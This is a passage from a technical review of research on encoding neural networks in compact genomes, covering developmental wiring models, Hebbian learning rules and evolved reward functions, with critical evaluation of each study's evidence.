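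The compressed networks may adapt faster to higher gravity because of their gait. Some uncompressed networks also learned to run normally, so comparing them with the compressed ones would test this. If both adapt equally quickly, then compression helps only by making that gait more likely.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about goals. The reward formula was the same with and without compression. The genome specified only a controller, so the cheetah inherited a way of moving, not a preference for one kind of movement. Several gaits earned similar rewards, and compression led training to one that the designers happened to want. If an unintended behavior had been simpler than the intended one, compression could have favored it. For example, in a game that awards a point whenever the player touches a wall, holding down one button is a very compressible way to score.

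Calling the tumbling "overfitting" also conflates overfitting with reward hacking. An overfitted gait fails when conditions change. In reward hacking, the agent is rewarded for behavior the designers did not want, and that behavior may work under any conditions. The uncompressed cheetah seems to have had both problems, but a regularizer is designed to address only overfitting.

### Fewer learning rules for a walking robot

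A small genome could also specify how a network learns. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, planned their experiments in advance to test whether a bottleneck improves generalization in networks of this kind. Their networks start each episode with random weights, and at every step each weight changes by

Δw = η(A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

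where oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the two neurons it connects. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which the activity of two neurons determines how the connection between them changes. Evolution sets the five numbers η, A, B, C and D. In earlier work by Najarro and Risi, every connection had its own rule, so the genome was five times as large as the network. Palm and colleagues expected that sharing a few rules among many connections would produce more general learning.

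The experiments could not properly test whether compression makes innate behavior generalize, because the networks with shared rules hardly learned. On the standard body of a four-legged robot, networks with one rule per connection traveled an average distance of 928. When each rule served an average of 32 or more connections, the averages were between −1 and 3. A different optimization method raised the best result to 555, still well below that of the networks with one rule per connection. Evolution had to find good rules and assign them to connections at the same time, and it is difficult to improve either before the other is roughly right.

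In *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, Pedersen and Risi (2021) avoided this problem by starting with a separate rule for each of 12,288 connections, then repeatedly merging similar rules and continuing evolution until 384 remained. Merging slightly improved the robots' performance on 30 altered bodies, but adding noise to the inputs during training helped about as much. Robots that started with few rules did worse, so evolution found a useful compact set more easily by starting with a large one.

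The genome also shrank less than the number of rules did, because it still has to specify which of the 384 rules each connection uses, at 9 bits per connection. If each parameter of a rule takes 32 bits, the total falls from about 1.97 million bits to 172,000, an 11-fold reduction instead of 32-fold.

### Regular wiring between modules

Hamidi and colleagues looked for a regularizing effect in the wiring between the modules of their growing network. Besides the parity task, they used delayed match-to-sample, in which the network indicates whether the latest digit matches the one n steps earlier. They ran each combination of training method and module size eight times.

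In direct training, the number of parameters grows in proportion to N × M², where M is the number of neurons per module and N is the length of the longest sequence, so doubling the module size quadruples the parameter count. With the g-network, each additional neuron per module adds about 20 parameters, and each additional module adds ten.

The generated weights were also more regular than directly trained ones. Across module sizes, the average correlation between the weights of different modules was 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. Within a module of 80 neurons, seven or fewer of the 80 possible basic patterns were enough to reconstruct the generated weights with 90 percent fidelity.

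Hamidi and colleagues interpret this regularity as a regularizing effect of the genomic bottleneck. Much of the regularity follows from the method, because a small g-network tends to produce similar weights for every module. The more informative result is that such regular weights solved the tasks at all. But the experiment did not test whether these weights generalize to longer sequences. The g-network learns a separate list of features for each module, so it has no list for modules it was not trained on.

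The researchers did test robustness, using networks that could handle sequences of up to 40 digits. They added random noise to the weights between modules:

W′ = W + ε · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here Δ is a matrix of random numbers, ‖Δ‖ is its overall size, and ε sets the total amount of noise. Both kinds of network were more robust with larger modules, and generated weights had a clear advantage only when modules had fewer than 60 neurons.

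The way the researchers added noise may explain part of this pattern. If ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, as is usual, the noise changes a typical weight in a module of M neurons by about ε/M. When ε is 4.6, that is 0.23 for 20 neurons and 0.06 for 80. The total noise was also the same for both training methods, although their weights differed in scale. If the generated weights were larger, the noise would have disturbed them proportionally less, whether or not they were more regular.

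Progress in training through the g-network also varied more with the random starting weights, and some g-networks took much longer than others to begin solving the tasks.

### Whether a larger genome would generalize better

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that more complex genetic systems should find more general solutions. In one example, an animal's nervous system might recognize only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognize snakes in general. Shuvaev and colleagues' hypothesis implies that a tight limit on the genome favors the general detector. Frank, by contrast, expects the general detector to evolve more readily in a system with many adjustable parts.

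The argument relies on a pattern in machine learning called double descent. Adding parameters to a model first reduces its errors on new cases, then increases them, and then, with many more parameters, reduces them again. The errors peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit all its training examples. Older statistical theory predicted only the first fall and the rise, which it attributed to the model memorizing noise.

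Fitting a curve to ten points shows how this can happen. With ten adjustable coefficients, usually only one curve of a given type passes through every point, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand coefficients, countless curves fit. Gradient descent that starts with all coefficients at zero tends to find one with small coefficients, which is often much smoother.

Frank draws on three explanations from machine learning. Simple solutions occupy larger regions of the space of parameter settings, so learning is more likely to find them. Spare parameters also make it easier to separate real patterns from noise, and they spread errors thinly, so a change in conditions is less likely to expose a large one. To apply this to biology, Frank treats regulatory connections as the parameters, past environments as the training data, and natural selection as the learning process. Complexity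 carries only a weak penalty in biology, so Frank expects evolution to pass the threshold. The theory predicts that yeast should generalize better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast.

Frank presents no new data, and yeast and bacteria differ in too many other ways for a comparison to be decisive. The theory also has to carry over from gradient descent to natural selection. The explanation based on large regions plausibly carries over, because random mutations are more likely to land in a large region than a small one. But selection can correct only a few harmful mutations per generation, which limits how many finely tuned parameters a genome can maintain.

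A large brain can develop from a small genome, so the two views are partly compatible. The MNIST p-network has about ten times as many parameters as there are training images, but its genome is too small to store the training labels. Labels for 60,000 images take up about 200,000 bits, more than three times the size of the genome at 32 bits per parameter. An animal could similarly have compact wiring rules and a large brain whose spare connections help it generalize from experience.

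The parameters in Frank's theory are mostly genetic, so the disagreement is about the genome itself. Both sides still attribute generalization to simple solutions. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that a storage limit excludes complicated solutions, while Frank argues that the search process favors simple ones. A large genome could hold a simple solution if most of its regulatory connections could vary without affecting behavior. The merged learning rules are consistent with this, since evolution did better when it started with many rules than with few.

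The MNIST results are consistent with both views. Innate accuracy on new images increased with the size of the genome, as Frank would expect, but older statistical theory also predicts this for models that are too small to memorize their training examples. A better test would be to evolve genomes on both sides of the interpolation threshold and measure their innate performance under new conditions.

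Selecting under varied conditions may matter more than genome size. Frank cites a 2008 study by Parter and colleagues in which circuits that evolved in varying environments generalized to new ones. Similarly, Fehrman and colleagues' CPPNs usually worked throughout development only if they had evolved at several ages. The cheetah's genome came from training under a single level of gravity, and its innate gait worked poorly when gravity increased.

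## Growing networks from cell types and local rules

HyperNEAT and the genomic bottleneck algorithm compute each weight in a single step from the coordinates or labels of two neurons. An animal's genome instead specifies cell types, the molecules on their surfaces and rules for growth, and many cells following those rules at once produce the wiring. A pattern that is easy to write as a function of position may be hard to grow, so models of development could lead to different conclusions about how much a small genome can specify.

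Development also produces different results from the same DNA. Nine-banded armadillos give birth to genetically identical quadruplets, and Lachi and colleagues cite evidence that chance differences in gene activity early in development have lasting effects on them. In fruit flies, random wiring differences in one group of brain cells contribute to differences in how individuals orient toward objects. A CPPN or g-network, by contrast, generates the same network every time.

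Researchers have modeled development in varying detail. Some identify a neuron by the genes it expresses instead of its coordinates, others also leave individual connections to chance, and a few grow the network cell by cell.

### Wiring rules as a matrix

In 2020 Dániel Barabási and Albert-László Barabási proposed a genetic model of the connectome, the complete set of connections in a nervous system. It covers the stage of development at which neurons have already moved into place and have to choose partners. Each neuron expresses certain genes, meaning that it makes the proteins they encode, and two neurons connect if their proteins are compatible:

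W = H(XOXᵀ)

Here X has a row for each neuron and a column for each gene, with a 1 wherever a neuron expresses a gene. O contains the wiring rules. A 1 in row a and column b means neurons expressing gene a send connections to neurons expressing gene b. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and H turns every positive result into a 1 (a connection) and everything else into a 0.

Take four neurons and two genes. Neurons A and B express gene 1, C expresses gene 2, and D expresses both. If the only rule is that gene 1 connects to gene 2, multiplying the matrices gives:

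| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A second rule connecting gene 2 to gene 1 would add five connections at once. With 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, X has 10,000 entries and O has 100, while the network has a million possible connections.

Barabási and Czégel (2021), in *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings*, showed that rules of this kind can reproducibly generate a wide range of network shapes. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, asked whether such rules can generate networks that perform a task. The 2023 study let X and O contain any numbers and left out H, so the product gives each connection a weight instead of a yes or no. Gradient descent can then adjust the genome directly. After each small batch of examples, the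 method updates X and O, then uses them to generate new weights that replace the old ones. Unlike the genomic bottleneck algorithm, it never copies trained weights into the genome.

The first network was a classifier for MNIST digits that connected 784 pixels directly to ten outputs. Nine genes matched the 93 percent accuracy of direct training but needed about 90 percent as many parameters, so the genome hardly compressed the network. Nine genes had to be enough in principle, because the classifier's choice depends only on the differences between its ten outputs, and nine genes can set all of those differences.

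Most of the genome consisted of X, which stores a separate list of gene expression for every neuron. A real genome has no such list. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same DNA, and a cell's position and history determine which genes it uses. In a second version, Barabási and colleagues placed the neurons on a grid and gave each gene a center. A neuron at distance d from the center expresses the gene at level

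e^(−(d/σ)²)

where σ sets how far the gene's influence spreads. Expression is 1 at the center, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at twice that distance. Each gene needs only three numbers per layer (two for the center and one for σ), however many neurons the layer has. The table shows innate accuracy on MNIST. The two-layer network has a hidden layer of 784 neurons.

| How the genome sets gene expression | Network | Genome parameters as a share of the weights | Innate accuracy |
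|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron by neuron, 1 gene | Single-layer | About 10% | Nearly 25% |
| Neuron by neuron, 5 genes | Single-layer | About 50% | Over 80% |
| By position | Single-layer | Under 2% | Over 80% |
| By position | Single-layer | 10% | About 93% |
| By position | Two-layer | 0.025% | Over 80% |
| By position | Two-layer | Under 0.1% | Over 90% |

A share of 0.025 percent is a compression ratio of about 4,000, with roughly 160 numbers specifying over 600,000 weights. The g-network's ratio was 1,038 at similar accuracy. The count of 160 excludes the gene expression of the ten output neurons, which the researchers set at random and never changed. Including it would add about 100 numbers, although a random seed could replace them. Training took 97 seconds on average, compared with 89 for an ordinary network of the same size.

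Barabási and colleagues also tested a non-biological encoding, which mixes fixed random patterns in learned proportions. The spatial wiring rules did better than this encoding on the single-layer network when the genome was very small, but the two were about equal on the two-layer network. The ratio of 4,000 is therefore stronger evidence that MNIST requires few adjustable numbers than that gene expression is a good encoding.

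Barabási and colleagues next tested LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 61,706 parameters. Its neurons share weights across the image, which they consider unbiological, so they gave each neuron its own weights, raising the total to 423,038. A genome of 29,457 numbers reached 96.7 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.95 percent for the ordinary LeNet-5. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a genome about as large as the ordinary network scored 52.5 percent, slightly above that network's 50.6 percent. Both scores are well below the 76 percent that g-networks achieved with a deeper network and a smaller genome.

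They also trained wiring rules for fast learning instead of innate performance. In each task, the network received one example of each of five handwritten characters, took two steps of gradient descent, and then had to classify new examples. The outer loop adjusted X and O to improve the score after those two steps. The best scores were 89.5 percent for a conventional network, 90.5 percent for one with tenfold compression, and 83.2 percent for the spatial version at 1,000-fold compression. As training continued, the conventional network began to overfit and lost accuracy, but the compressed ones did not. This is better evidence that compression regularizes than most of the transfer experiments with g-networks provide, though it concerns readiness to learn rather than innate performance.

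### Leaving individual connections to chance

A patch of cortex contains over 100 genetic types of neuron, and the genome specifies how likely each type is to connect to every other, as Maass explains in *How can neuromorphic hardware attain brain-like functional capabilities?* (2023). A table for 100 types has 10,000 probabilities. At eight bits each, the table takes up 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, regardless of how many neurons the brain has.

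Stöckl, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *A new framework for modeling innate capabilities*, encode only such probabilities, not individual weights. Their genome, the probabilistic skeleton, gives the chance of a connection between two neurons based on their types and the distance between their cell bodies. Each network is one random draw from these probabilities and consists of spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses as real neurons do. Without any learning, the networks could recognize particular patterns of input over space and time, control movement and generate patterns of their own.

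A circuit can rely on the total input from a large population of neurons even though nobody can predict which neurons provide it. If each of 1,000 neurons of one type has a 10 percent chance of connecting to a certain cell, that cell receives about 100 connections, give or take 9 or 10. With only ten such neurons, it receives one on average, and often none.

Stöckl and colleagues found that the method works only with a substantial number of neuron types. With a single type, only distance would distinguish one potential partner from another. The need for many types may help explain why the cortex has so many. According to Maass, the simulations did not use the differences in how the types fire, which could add further abilities.

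*A new framework* left open how the results would compare with precise wiring at the same size. Lachi and colleagues, working with Zador, built a version that gradient descent can train. For each pair of cell types, the genome stores an average weight μ and a spread σ. The weight of each individual connection is then

w = μ + σε

where ε is a new random number, usually between −2 and 2. Because w changes smoothly with μ and σ, gradient descent can adjust both. The training formula also penalizes distributions that stray too far from a preset one, and the penalty becomes infinite if σ reaches zero. Some randomness therefore always remains. Lachi and colleagues use this to explain why the g-network did better at low compression, since it can set exact weights when the genome has room for them.

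The advantage of cell types at high compression is harder to interpret. A g-network can give each neuron different connections, while the cell-type genome treats all neurons of a type alike, so the two differ in more than randomness. In the CIFAR experiments, the cell-type genome also generated only the fully connected layers, so its task was easier than that of the genomes in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments.

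Two movement tasks give a better idea of how much the randomness lowers performance. When every hidden neuron had its own type, so that there was no compression, the sampled networks earned about 75 percent as much reward as a conventional network on Ant, a simulated four-legged body, and about 45 percent as much on HalfCheetah. As the number of types decreased, performance fell gradually until there were about 16 types, and steeply below that.

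### What variation may gain

Lachi and colleagues argue that variation also has benefits. On the Ant task, with 64 cell types, their randomly drawn networks did substantially better on average than a "mean network" in which every weight had its average value.

Their explanation depends on how the error changes around the average weights. For a single weight,

average error − error at the average ≈ ½λσ²

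where λ measures curvature. If the error curves upward like a bowl, λ is positive and random variation makes things worse. If it curves downward like a hilltop, λ is negative and almost any step away from the top is an improvement. With λ = −2 and σ = 0.5, variation lowers the average error by 0.25. In a full network, the effects in all directions add up, and Lachi and colleagues argue that training tends to increase σ in the directions where the error curves downward.

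This does not show that random wiring is better than precise wiring. In the mean network, all neurons of a type have identical weights, so 128 hidden neurons of 64 types can do little more than 64 neurons could. Also, only the random networks were scored during training. A conventional network trained with exact weights from the start outperformed both.

The stronger argument for variation is that environments change. Suppose wet and dry years alternate, and an animal leaves three offspring in a year that suits its brain and none in a year that does not. A lineage in which every brain suits wet years dies out in the first dry one. If the same genome produces wet-year and dry-year brains in equal numbers, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 every year. Offspring inherit the genome that produces both kinds of brain, rather than their parent's particular kind.

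To see whether their genome could produce such variety, Lachi and colleagues drew 100 networks for Ant and tested them on the normal body and on one with longer legs. Scores varied widely, but networks that did well with one body also tended to do well with the other (a correlation of 0.64). Some networks were therefore better overall, and that kind of variety does not hedge against change. On a simulated four-legged robot, success on rough ground and success on stairs were almost uncorrelated (0.065), so different networks were good at different terrains. It is unclear how varied the training was, because the genome trained on all terrains according to the article's text but only on stairs according to a figure caption. The experiment also did not simulate populations over generations, so whether the variety is worth the loss in average performance remains open.

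Matrix rules can also be combined with cell types. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) proposes using the Barabási form to generate the table of connection probabilities between types from the interactions of a few genes. With 100 types, 10 genes and one list of genes for each type, 1,100 numbers would replace the table's 10,000 probabilities.

### Growing a network from one neuron

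The models so far start with all their neurons in place. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, let the genome determine how many neurons there are. Their genome consists of three small networks, and every neuron runs a copy of the same three, much as nearly all cells in a body carry the same DNA. Each neuron also has a state, a short list of numbers that can differ from neuron to neuron. Growth starts from a single neuron and proceeds in cycles:

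1. Each neuron receives the states of the neurons it connects to, and the first small network uses them to update its own state. This repeats until a message could have crossed the whole network.
2. The second small network reads each neuron's state and decides whether that neuron divides.
3. A new neuron connects to its parent and to the parent's immediate neighbors. Its starting state is the average of the states of the neurons it came from.
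4. The third small network sets the weight of each connection from the states of the two neurons. In some versions, the program then removes very weak connections.

After a fixed number of cycles, some neurons become inputs and others outputs, and the finished network is scored on the task. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, uses this score to adjust the three small networks. The grown network does not learn, so the score measures innate performance.

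For CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart, the network grew from one neuron to 2, 4, 5 and finally 10. It kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in all 100 trials. On Lunar Lander, where the network lands a spacecraft softly on changing terrain, the average score was 116, below the 200 that counts as solving the task. Scores varied widely between landings, with a standard deviation of 124.

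| Task | Genome parameters | Weights in the grown network | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (is exactly one of two inputs on?) | 14 | 7 | 0.5 |
| CartPole | 162 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 868 | 78 | 0.09 |

All of these genomes are larger than the networks they produce, so the experiments do not test the effect of a storage limit. They do impose a decoding limit, since the genome can affect the network only through growth. Najarro and colleagues note that genome size does not depend on how long growth continues, so longer growth would eventually produce a network larger than its genome.

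A second version, which gradient descent can train, grew larger networks, but its genome had no way to learn when to stop growing. On Lunar Lander, its score rose to 130 with 37 neurons and then fell to 110 with 77. On digit images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, it reached 93 percent accuracy with 98 neurons and 91 percent with 106. On HalfCheetah, where the genome was trained to imitate recorded behavior, the network scored 29, compared with 43.1 for a conventional network trained by imitation in an earlier study.

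Growth by local rules also tends to make neurons alike, because they all run the same program, average their states with their neighbors' and start as averages of their parents. In 2024 Eleni Nisioti, Risi and others found that grown networks must keep their neurons different to control behavior well. One way was to keep part of each neuron's state separate from its neighbors' states, and another was to let neurons inhibit their neighbors.

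### Grown networks that keep changing

Neural developmental programs stop changing their networks when growth ends. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) tested what happens if the weights keep changing during the task. They used MorphoNAS, in which a genome of 54 numbers controls three simulated chemicals. Growth starts from one cell on a grid. Cells release the chemicals, which spread and suppress each other, and the local concentrations determine whether a cell divides, becomes a neuron or does nothing. Neurons then grow fibers along the chemical gradients, and connections over longer distances are weaker.

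Medvid and colleagues first generated 50,000 random genomes and tested the network grown from each on CartPole. Only 4.7 percent of the networks kept the pole up for an average of at least 200 of the 500 steps. For comparison, the researchers took 2,362 of the better networks and, for each, generated five random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections. Of these 11,810 random networks, 0.56 percent reached the 200-step average, about an eighth of the rate for the grown networks. Growth therefore seems to favor useful wiring even before selection. But the random networks also had a different distribution of weights, so the arrangement of connections may not explain the whole difference.

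The networks then performed the task again while their weights changed at every step:

Δw = η·xᵢ·xⱼ − λ·w

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, and λ makes weights decay. A positive η strengthens connections between neurons that are active together (Hebbian learning), while a negative η weakens them (anti-Hebbian learning). Medvid and colleagues tried 75 combinations of η and λ on every network and recorded the best one.

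| Average steps without plasticity | Networks | Average gain with each network's best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 47,638 | 2.2 |
| 200 to 350 | 1,235 | 35.7 |
| 350 to 450 | 256 | 60.6 |
| 450 to 475 | 102 | 22.5 |
| 475 or more | 769 | 7.7 |

Plasticity could improve a network that already worked fairly well, but it could not make up for poor wiring. The best networks gained little, partly because they had little room to improve. Choosing the best of 75 settings favors lucky results, so the researchers picked settings on half of the episodes and tested them on the other half. Between 74 and 92 percent of the advantage remained.

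No single setting suited all the networks. Even the best common setting lost 52 to 100 percent of the gain, depending on the group. Anti-Hebbian learning generally worked better in the middle groups, but its advantage there was even larger in the random networks, so growth does not explain it.

Plasticity helped more when conditions changed. In one test, gravity doubled after 200 steps without any signal to the network. Turning plasticity on only at that point provided about two thirds of the benefit of having it on throughout, so the networks were adapting to the new conditions and not just benefiting from earlier adjustments.

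In evolution experiments, however, this ability brought no benefit. Medvid and colleagues evolved growth genomes with no plasticity, with a fixed plasticity setting, or with η and λ as two extra genes, running each version 30 times. On CartPole, all three reached a perfect score within a generation or two. The task is too easy to separate them, because about 1.5 percent of random genomes keep the pole up for at least 475 steps, so a starting population of 50 has roughly even odds of containing one. On Acrobot, where the network has to swing up a two-part pendulum, the three versions again finished with similar scores. When part of the pendulum became heavier midway through, the evolved wiring coped with the change without learning. The version with extra genes did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

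These genomes compressed their networks modestly. The CartPole networks that evolved without plasticity typically had 100 neurons and 328 connections, about six times as many connections as the genome had numbers.

### Innate performance and developmental realism

No experiment has compared growth with a g-network using the same task and genome size. The closest evidence comes from the HalfCheetah task, on which three groups have each compared their method's score with a conventional network's.

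| Encoding | Score relative to a conventional network | Size of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| g-network (Shuvaev and colleagues) | Close to 100% | About a fifth of the network |
| Random weights between cell types (Lachi and colleagues) | About 45% | No compression |
| Neural developmental program (Najarro and colleagues) | 67% | Larger than the network |

The studies used different simulators and training methods, so the table cannot be used to rank cell types against growth. But both approaches fell well short of conventional training even though neither had to compress anything, while the g-network came close with a genome a fifth the size of the network. So far, making development more realistic has mostly lowered innate performance. The exception, position-dependent gene expression, did well on MNIST, but that model computes its weights in one step and leaves out both chance and growth.

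Part of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of finding good growth rules, since a small change early in development can alter everything that follows. Growth can produce capable circuits without learning. Lachi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Dániel Barabási and others blocked all neuronal activity in fish during development, which prevented them from learning. As soon as activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw.

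## Innate motivation: encoding rewards instead of actions

A young fish that swims toward food may have inherited the movements, or it may have inherited a preference for food and learned which movements bring it closer. The experiments so far have measured the first case, innate behavior. In the second, innate motivation, the genome sets only a reward or evaluation signal, and the animal has to learn which actions lead to it.

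### Telling a want from a reflex

Innate behavior and innate motivation can look the same in a stable environment. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the environment so that the old action no longer brings its usual outcome, then observing what the animal learns to do.

A rat may back away from the smell of fox because it has a fixed response to the smell or because it finds the smell unpleasant. Testing the rat in a box where backing away makes the smell stronger and pressing a lever removes it could distinguish the two. A rat with only the fixed response would keep backing away. If the rat learns to press the lever, its genome probably makes getting rid of the smell rewarding, since none of its ancestors pressed levers.

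Passing this test is more informative than failing it. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger tested chicks with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so a chick could reach the food only by running away from it. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. They surely wanted the food, but their tendency to run toward it was too strong for them to learn to run away from it.

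The test also requires the reward to come from the animal itself. If the experimenter fed the rat after every press, learning to press would show only that the rat likes food. This requirement matters for artificial agents because a programmer usually writes their reward.

### Inherited layers in a four-legged robot

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Genes in Intelligent Agents*, reported that simulated robots were born with instincts to move toward reward. The robots had to cross an arena full of obstacles, and at every step they received

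reward = γv − δ‖a‖²

where v is the speed toward the finishing line, ‖a‖ is the overall size of the forces at the joints, and γ and δ are constants. Each robot had two networks with six layers of weights. The actor chose the forces, and the critic learned to predict how much reward would follow from each situation.

Every generation had 50 robots, each trained for 50 episodes on one of four kinds of terrain. The robots then competed in groups of three, and the winners could pass some of their trained layers on to later generations. A newborn's other layers started with random weights. Feng and colleagues compared different combinations of inherited layers over 100 generations and found that the benefit came mainly from the last two layers of the actor.

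Newborns with these two layers moved slowly but fairly directly toward the finishing line before any learning. Their penalty for using force was 7 percent of that of random newborns, which thrashed about. They also learned faster than random newborns, both on the four original terrains and on four new ones. On sand dunes, one of the new terrains, they earned more reward at birth than the random ones did in their whole lives.

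This behavior looks much more like a reflex than a desire. The inherited layers are in the part of the robot that produces forces, and the new terrains changed the obstacles but not the direction of the finishing line. If the finishing line had been behind the robots, the newborns would presumably have set off the wrong way. They might then have learned to turn around, but only because the researchers' formula, their only learning signal, rewarded it.

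Even the reflex may be crude, because the inherited layers receive the robot's measurements through four layers of random weights that differ from one newborn to the next. An inherited response to a particular measurement would therefore be unreliable. It would be much easier to inherit a tendency to use small forces, or a constant pattern of force that happens to push the robot forward.

The critic is closer to motivation because it evaluates situations, but inheriting its layers brought almost no benefit. This isn't evidence that motivation can't be inherited, because the critic only predicts the reward, and every robot received the same reward formula. A newborn robot's critic also doesn't affect its actions until learning begins.

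Feng and colleagues compare the selection of layers to the genomic bottleneck. However, their genome is a direct copy of the layers' weights, not a smaller code that generates them. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, it holds 2,744 of the actor's 11,144 parameters, or about a quarter. The inheritance is also Lamarckian, because the copied weights include what the parent learned. In a follow-up, *Transferring Core Knowledge via Learngenes*, Feng, Wang and Geng (2024) copied about 20 percent of the parameters of image classifiers. This improved later learning, but the experiments did not involve motivation.

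### The best reward is not fitness

An experiment on innate motivation has to let the outer loop choose the reward. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined the best reward function as

r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is its fitness. They then asked whether r* simply rewards whatever counts as fitness.

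In their first experiment, an agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food, but the agent had to eat it in the single time step when the box was half-open, or the food escaped. Each meal added one to the agent's fitness. The reward could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed, which gave seven combinations. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 ways of assigning rewards to these combinations and let the agent learn from each. The table shows the best assignments for agents that lived 10,000 steps.

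| Situation | Best reward overall | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.005 |

The best reward function made opening a box rewarding in itself, even though opening a box adds nothing to fitness. Agents with this reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed again. Some reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but this was harmful because the agents didn't take the time to eat.

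In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still rewarded opening them, so agents practiced this skill before it was useful and were ready to eat the food when it appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play.

These agents pass the test for innate motivation. The boxes were in different corners in different environments, so no fixed route would have worked in all of them, and agents with the same reward function learned whichever route they needed. Choosing one of 54,000 reward functions takes only 16 bits, whereas a table that lists one of six actions for each of 36 squares and seven situations takes about 650 bits and suits only one arrangement of the boxes. The 16 bits do not include the learning method or the ability to recognize a half-open box, which the researchers provided.

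The second experiment made the difference between reward and fitness much larger. A worm appeared at the end of one of three corridors, and each time the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could not see the worm from a distance. Its reward was a weighted sum of eating and novelty, with novelty defined as

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps scores 0.5, and repeating it after ten scores 0.9.

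| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It kept returning to places where it had once found food, because it planned with a learned model of the environment that did not account for where it had already looked. When it was given a strong preference for novelty, it went around all the corridors.

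Singh and colleagues conclude that a good reward function compensates for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or incomplete information. With unlimited time, full information and a suitable learning method, a reward for fitness alone would be enough. They also see no sharp line between motives such as hunger and curiosity, because both are predictors of reproductive success, though hunger is a more direct one. Their experiments used a nearly exhaustive computer search, so they show which rewards work best but not whether evolution would find them.

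### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution set both innate behavior and innate motivation. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), evolution determined the starting weights of an action network, which encoded the behavior, and an evaluation network, which encoded the motivation. During an agent's life, learning adjusted the action network, guided by the evaluation network's output. The genome listed the weights directly, so the experiment did not involve compression.

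More recent simulations have left out innate behavior altogether. In the model of Kanagawa and Doya (2024), *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, every newborn starts with a random network and inherits only two numbers, which set its reward:

reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used)

Agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Those with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, so selection happens without an explicit fitness score. Offspring inherit the two weights with small random changes, and occasionally a large one. The weights started near zero. Each of the five runs lasted 300 to 400 generations.

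The weight on food became positive in almost all agents in every run. Kanagawa and Doya expected the weight on force to become negative, since moving uses energy. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. They suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns explore before they have found any food, although it wastes energy later. When the food kept shifting from corner to corner, the weight on force was mostly negative in all five runs. In a small arena where food was easy to find, neither weight changed much, probably because agents survived regardless of what they found rewarding.

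*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators. The prey inherited four reward weights, for eating, moving, being close to other prey and being close to a predator. Five runs in the same world led to different motivations. After about 500 generations, most prey in three runs had a negative weight for predators, which the researchers interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey found predators rewarding, but they also found other prey strongly rewarding and may have relied on the safety of groups. In one run, a lineage that stayed in groups coexisted for millions of steps with a lineage that turned away from predators, until the fearful one became more numerous.

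Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had wider mouths and caught them more easily. Predators with the widest mouths often evolved a negative reward for eating, which Kanagawa and Doya suggest kept them from hunting too many prey. In one run where the predators had high rewards for eating and for being near prey, the prey population fell suddenly and the predators then died out.

In a version with fixed pitfalls instead of predators, an agent that fell into a pitfall lost 10 units of energy, as much as it gained from ten pieces of food. Yet in all five runs in which the population survived, agents evolved to find pitfalls rewarding, probably because uneaten food piled up around the pitfalls, so an agent that approached them usually ate well and could survive an occasional fall.

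This attraction shows how an inherited want differs from a learned strategy. If the food were spread evenly, an agent that approached pitfalls only to find food could learn to stay away. An agent with an inherited attraction would still find them rewarding and keep learning to approach them. Kanagawa and Doya did not test this, but it follows from their reward formula.

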